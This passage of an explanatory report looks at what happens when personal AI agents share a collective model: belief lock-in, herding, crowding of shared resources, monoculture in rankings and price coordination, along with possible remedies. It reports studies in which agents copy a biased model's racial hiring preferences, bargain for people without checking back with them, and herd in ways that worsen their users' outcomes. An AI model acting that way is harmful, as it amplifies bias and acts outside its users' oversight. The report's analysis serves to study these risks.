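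The theory also assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same thing. If Tom likes long answers and Ana likes short ones, neither is mistaken, and bringing them to a common view would be a failure of personalisation. The theory fits better when the question is what most people want. If two-thirds of users like short answers, and everyone at first assumes that others share their taste, then in the example without AI everyone ends up believing that 76% do. An agent might then use that figure to choose defaults for a new user.

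The users of a real network would also keep supplying evidence by correcting their agents. In another model, from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), people keep gathering evidence, but a false belief can still become permanent. In every round, each person makes a new observation, reports an overall belief to an AI, and hears back the AI's combination of everyone's reports. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report greater confidence, and hear that confidence back from the AI.

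Recycled confidence grows if the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 people and both trust values at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so recycled confidence grows by 21% on each trip from people to the AI and back. New observations add only a fixed amount, so they soon stop mattering, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong value. With both trust values at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the recycled confidence dies away and people converge on the truth. An AI that averages people's reports instead of adding up their confidence would keep the product below 1, provided that nobody trusts it more than their own evidence.

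### What experiments have tested

Acemoglu and colleagues leave experiments to future work, and no published study appears to have tested their theorems on real people by early December 2026. Other studies have tested parts of the loop:

- **From AI to people:** *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly.
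- **From a model's output to the next model:** In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a model labelled images that later became its training data. For a set of activities where 20% to 40% of the people were women, the share it labelled as women fell below 10% within 16 rounds. In a separate image test, accuracy rose over the rounds as the dataset grew, so an operator watching only accuracy could miss growing bias.
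- **The full loop, with simulated people:** Qiu and colleagues had 100 language-model agents consult an AI authority that drew its views from theirs. On all four political and social topics tested, the agents converged on an extreme position. The instructions told them how much to trust the authority, so this shows only that the loop can work this way.

Qiu and colleagues also analyzed roughly 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to fall faster after the model changed version. But among GPT-3.5 users, variety rose over the whole period, and the study didn't measure whether people's beliefs became less accurate.

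*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a shared memory. Agents with invented personalities took turns picking four of 48 new songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. In some groups, they could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in others the list was also sorted by popularity. A separate group of 1,440 agents chose without this information, which showed what agents liked independently.

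The counts pulled all 13 models tested away from their independent choices. For every model, with sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Hashemi and colleagues compared this with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of 16 groups, the human rankings moved closer to independent taste in the second half of the experiment. The models showed almost no such correction on average with sorted lists.

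The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to music while the agents read lyrics. More capable models herded less, and with sorted lists GPT-5 departed from its independent choices only about as much as people did. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, as they would in a network with one collective model.

### Recording where a belief came from

An agent can mark whether its user made a choice unaided or after a suggestion. In the earlier example, nineteen of twenty users on a route chose economy. If agents had preselected economy for fifteen of those nineteen, only five users chose unaided, so the evidence for economy is four out of five rather than nineteen out of twenty.

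This removes some of the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model. Each agent could mark choices on its user's device and send only the unaided ones, so the operator wouldn't need a central log of what everybody saw. But an agent can't tell whether Tom picked economy because a friend's agent had recommended it to the friend. It would also discard most of its data if its user accepted nearly every suggestion.

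### Holding some users out

The operator can keep a random group of users off the collective model and compare their choices with everyone else's. A group of about 1,100 is enough to estimate the share of all users who make a given choice to within 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. If 60% of this group choose economy but 80% of other users do, the network has probably created some of the demand it measures.

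People in the held-out group get a less capable agent, and they still talk to friends who use the network. The operator could instead switch off the collective model for a random 1% of each person's requests. This would spread the disadvantage more evenly, but the choices would then come from people the model has already influenced. A group of 1,100 also contains very few people with rare needs.

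Holding users out reveals the effects of feedback but not a bias that people had from the start. For example, people who have never used the model may enjoy flattery just as much as those who have. To detect such a bias, the operator needs a different measurement, such as asking people a week later whether the advice was good. Few will reply, but a few hundred considered answers can reveal an error present in millions of instant ratings.

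### Updating more slowly

Slow updating makes sense when the first model came from a representative sample of independent choices. It is risky when some groups supplied most of the data, as in the example where the majority had 90% of the weight. Slow updating also delays corrections. With ρ = 0.9, about 35% of a bad output remains after ten updates, even if everything the AI has learned since is right. An operator that updates slowly should therefore keep earlier versions and be able to restore one immediately, as OpenAI did.

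### Reporting disagreement

In Kohli's main test, the nine models' majority verdict was right 91% of the time when they were unanimous and 63% when they weren't. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, although agreement is only weak reassurance. Even with secure aggregation, a network could report how much its users differ along with the average. If every agent also sends the square of its number, the server can calculate the spread from the two totals. For the 0.4, −0.2 and 0 in the earlier example, the average is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the average is a poor guide to any one user's preference. Releasing the second total uses more of the privacy budget.

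Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check can't detect an error if the models accept a false claim and reject its opposite. It would find no errors in a standard reward model, because the Bradley-Terry formula always gives "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" probabilities that add up to 1.

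An agent can also reduce herding by changing how it presents the average. "Most users choose economy" is the kind of signal that caused herding in the song experiment. The agent could first ask what its user wants and then mention that most people choose differently. Tom can still change his mind, but the network will have a record of what he wanted before he heard about everyone else.

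## What happens when many agents act on the same shared preferences at once?

As a group, agents can fail their users even when everything they have learned is correct. Suppose a noodle bar and a pizzeria have 500 seats each, and 1,000 people ask their agents to pick one for Friday evening. The collective model correctly scores the noodle bar slightly higher, so every agent picks it. The noodle bar has to turn 500 people away, even though the pizzeria has 500 empty seats.

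If each agent had tossed a coin, the number going to the noodle bar would have had a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. On a typical evening, 516 people would go to one restaurant and 484 to the other, so only 16 would miss out.

Each agent made a good choice by its own standard, because the noodle bar is better for anyone who gets a seat. But with everyone else heading there, its user has only a 50% chance of a seat, compared with a certain one at the pizzeria, and no agent could work that out from its user's preferences alone.

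Personalisation helps if tastes differ. If 60% of users prefer the noodle bar and every agent follows its own user, 600 people go there and 100 miss out. If a collective model turns that 60/40 split into 100/0, as described earlier, all 1,000 go there and 500 miss out.

The economist Brian Arthur described this kind of problem in 1994, using a Santa Fe bar called El Farol. *Shedding light on El Farol* sets out his version, in which 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If they all trust a forecast of a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains that people's expectations are forced to diverge because either forecast makes itself false. In Arthur's simulations, people with varied forecasting rules filled about 60 seats on average,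 but a network that gives every agent the same forecast removes that variety.

### When a more accurate ranking makes everyone worse off

A common ranking can also do harm when nobody is turned away. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

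For example, three candidates might be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm. Each evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the person each firm hires.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
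|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each ends up with slightly worse hires than if neither had. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a separate ranking gives the firm that chooses second another chance to notice them.

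Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the candidate at the top of either one is better on average than the candidate just below.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold for the type of error in the example. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in judging each candidate follow a bell curve. They can fail with other types of error or with more candidates. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to longer lists, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

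The algorithm also has to be only a little better than the evaluators for both firms to gain from sharing it. In the example, they gain once it puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. When sharing does cause losses, they can be small: Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case where the firms lose about 4% and another where three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct much worse cases, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

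Personal agents would face the same problem when their users want things only one person can have, such as a flat. If the collective model underrates ground-floor flats, every agent overlooks the same good one. However, the hiring model assumes that both firms place the same value on each candidate, while Ana and Tom may want different flats.

### Agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built in which agents buy from other agents. They ran it with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. Customers' agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the researchers gave them the three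 best matches.

Every model strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third usually won almost none of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A thousand agents with this bias would favour whichever restaurant replied first, even if their users had nothing else in common.

Shared preferences can't explain this bias, because the researchers wrote the orders so that an offer tailored to one customer would not satisfy another. The bias must come from the models or from the program that ran them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

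### One warning on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of receiving the same message. In its traffic experiment, 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every day. A trip takes 20 + 80s minutes on a road chosen by a share s of the agents. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and choosing by coin toss would give an average of 60.8 minutes.

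Every agent had its own recent travel times. The researchers varied the message sent to all of them, and also tested two of the messages on groups of 20 people.

| Daily message | Agents' average trip | People's average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | – |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes | – |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | 62 minutes |

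With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. When the split was 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The pattern lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs.

People who read the same warning stayed close to an even split, with some consistently following the tip and others consistently avoiding it, so the message alone doesn't cause the crowding. Sharing a model didn't cause it alone either, because the same agents spread out fairly well when they got only the tip. For this model, the crowding came from giving the same message to agents that reacted to it in the same way. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road with only the tip when it used its default level of reasoning.

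The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers did not mix models in one group, so the experiment doesn't show whether using several companies' models would help.

In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If real agents behaved like this, the crowding would hurt people who let an agent choose and benefit those who chose for themselves.

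### The same attitude, or different models

Experiments based on El Farol come closer to testing shared preferences. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three agents repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve only one at a time. In some runs, all three received the same personality description. Three optimists overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, three trend-followers in 81%, and three cautious agents in 25%. Three agents that each made requests at random one time in three would have overloaded it in 26%.

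A shared attitude can therefore make a large difference, but agents can avoid overload and still serve users poorly. Across all the runs, the longest streak without success for agents that made few requests averaged 73.5 rounds.

In runs with four agents and room for two, larger models caused overload 72.5% of the time and smaller models 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin tosses. But Mori and Johnson also changed other factors between those runs, and several of the models are now old.

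Using different models does not reliably prevent agents from overloading a shared resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) gave seven agents a resource with room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than half, a mix of models that learned from experience caused more overload than identical agents that made random requests. With more room, the mix almost eliminated overload. The models were tiny and dated, so the exact threshold may not carry over to personal agents.

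None of these experiments gave agents a collective model trained on real users' preferences. A common base model can clearly make agents act alike, but the further effect of sharing learned preferences is still inferred from examples like the two restaurants.

### Could a common model coordinate prices?

Sellers can profit from acting alike. If landlords use the same model to set rents, it might keep them from undercutting one another, even if they never communicate.

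RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that helps landlords set rents. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent cuts and aligned prices. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, under which RealPage must:

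- stop using competitors' confidential data when the software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old;
- avoid models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices;
- accept a court-appointed monitor, for three years according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025).

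A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), so the Justice Department's claims against RealPage ended without a trial on whether the company had broken the law. The court later issued a separate consent judgment for LivCor, one of the landlords (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*).

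The comparison with personal agents fails in several ways. Ana and Tom are mostly buyers, who gain when prices fall, while RealPage's customers were competing sellers, who all gain when rents rise. Ana and Tom's agents also choose among prices that somebody else has set. And a network that learns that they like short answers or noodles isn't passing one competitor's confidential prices to another.

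The greater danger for buyers is that sellers learn the preferences the network has learned. If the collective model shows that most users would pay £30 for a meal that now costs £20, the restaurant has a good reason to charge more, and it could do so without any agreement between sellers.

The comparison fits better when users sell things. Suppose 1,000 people rent out spare rooms through their agents, and the shared memory contains the note "rooms here go for £90, so refuse anything less". Every agent that follows the note helps keep rents up, much as RealPage's software allegedly did. The network could borrow rules from the settlement, for instance by keeping current prices and users' minimum prices out of the shared memory.

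### What agents would have to disclose to avoid a crowd

There are several ways to spread people between the restaurants, and they require agents to disclose very different amounts.

| Remedy | What an agent discloses | People without a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | About 16 |
| Prices | That its user accepts the posted price | Few, if the price is right |
| Reservations | Its user's choice, time and usually name | None |
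| Capacity signals | Nothing, if restaurants count their own free seats | From none to 500, depending on how agents react |
| Direct negotiation | Its user's alternatives and how much they matter | None, if agents make enough swaps |

**Random choice** works well when options are nearly equal. Instead of always picking the option with the higher score, an agent could use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into probabilities. If the noodle bar scores 0.1 more than the pizzeria, each agent picks it 52.5% of the time, so about 525 people go there and 25 don't get a seat. If it scores 1 more, about 731 people go there, and this amount of randomness no longer prevents a crowd. The probabilities also need to account for the number of seats. If one restaurant had 900 seats and the other 100, coin tosses would leave about 400 people without a seat.

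Agents that share information each need their own random number to spread out their choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with nine agents that each had one job and one last chance to run it. One server could take six jobs and the other two. The agents were correctly told that the larger server was working again, much as they might learn it from a note in a shared memory. In four of the five models tested, almost every agent that gave a valid answer chose the larger server, so about six jobs ran when eight could have. If the agents had chosen at random using the best possible rule, an average of 7.4 jobs would have run.

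The researchers then showed each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the nine numbers differed, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents saw the same number, the averages were only 5.12 and 5.50, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept choosing the larger server. When every agent was given a rule for which server to use with which numbers, Haiku and Sol followed it, but GPT-6 Luna did not benefit in the same way. Having ordinary software make the random choice would be safer than leaving it to the language model.

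**Prices** work well when people differ in how much they care. Suppose users value the noodle bar at £0 to £4 more than the pizzeria, spread evenly across that range. A £2 surcharge at the noodle bar then sends 500 people to each restaurant. The restaurant learns only who accepted the price, but the surcharge favours people with more money as well as people who love noodles. It also fails if everyone values the difference at exactly £2, because the two options are then equally good and agents using the same tie-breaking rule would all choose the same restaurant.

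**Reservations** guarantee a seat, and an agent has to share its user's plans only with the restaurant. But the fastest agents would get the seats at the noodle bar. The restaurant could instead collect requests for ten minutes and draw lots. Agents that book both restaurants and cancel one later would still waste seats unless the restaurants required a deposit.

**Capacity signals**, such as "the pizzeria has 500 free seats", can move the crowd to the place they advertise. On the two roads, telling agents yesterday's travel times still left them far from an even split. Warning only some of them worked better. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw yesterday's times, trips averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all warned. But users may not trust an operator that deliberately tells their agents different things.

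The format of a signal also matters. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, and in one setting Claude agents did the reverse. A format that spreads out one company's agents could therefore make another's cluster.

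**Direct negotiation** can account for how much people care. Tom's agent could give up his noodle bar seat because it is Ana's anniversary. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week bargaining over the belongings of 69 employees without checking back with them, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, people rated the deals as fair.

The stronger model got better prices. In parallel runs, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The people Haiku represented did not seem to notice. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

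Negotiation also requires the most disclosure. Ana's agent has to mention the anniversary, and Tom's can't check whether it is true. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, so most agents could talk to only a few others. A standing offer of £5 to anyone who moves to the pizzeria would produce some of the same swaps, and an agent that accepted it would reveal only that its user prefers £5 to the noodles.
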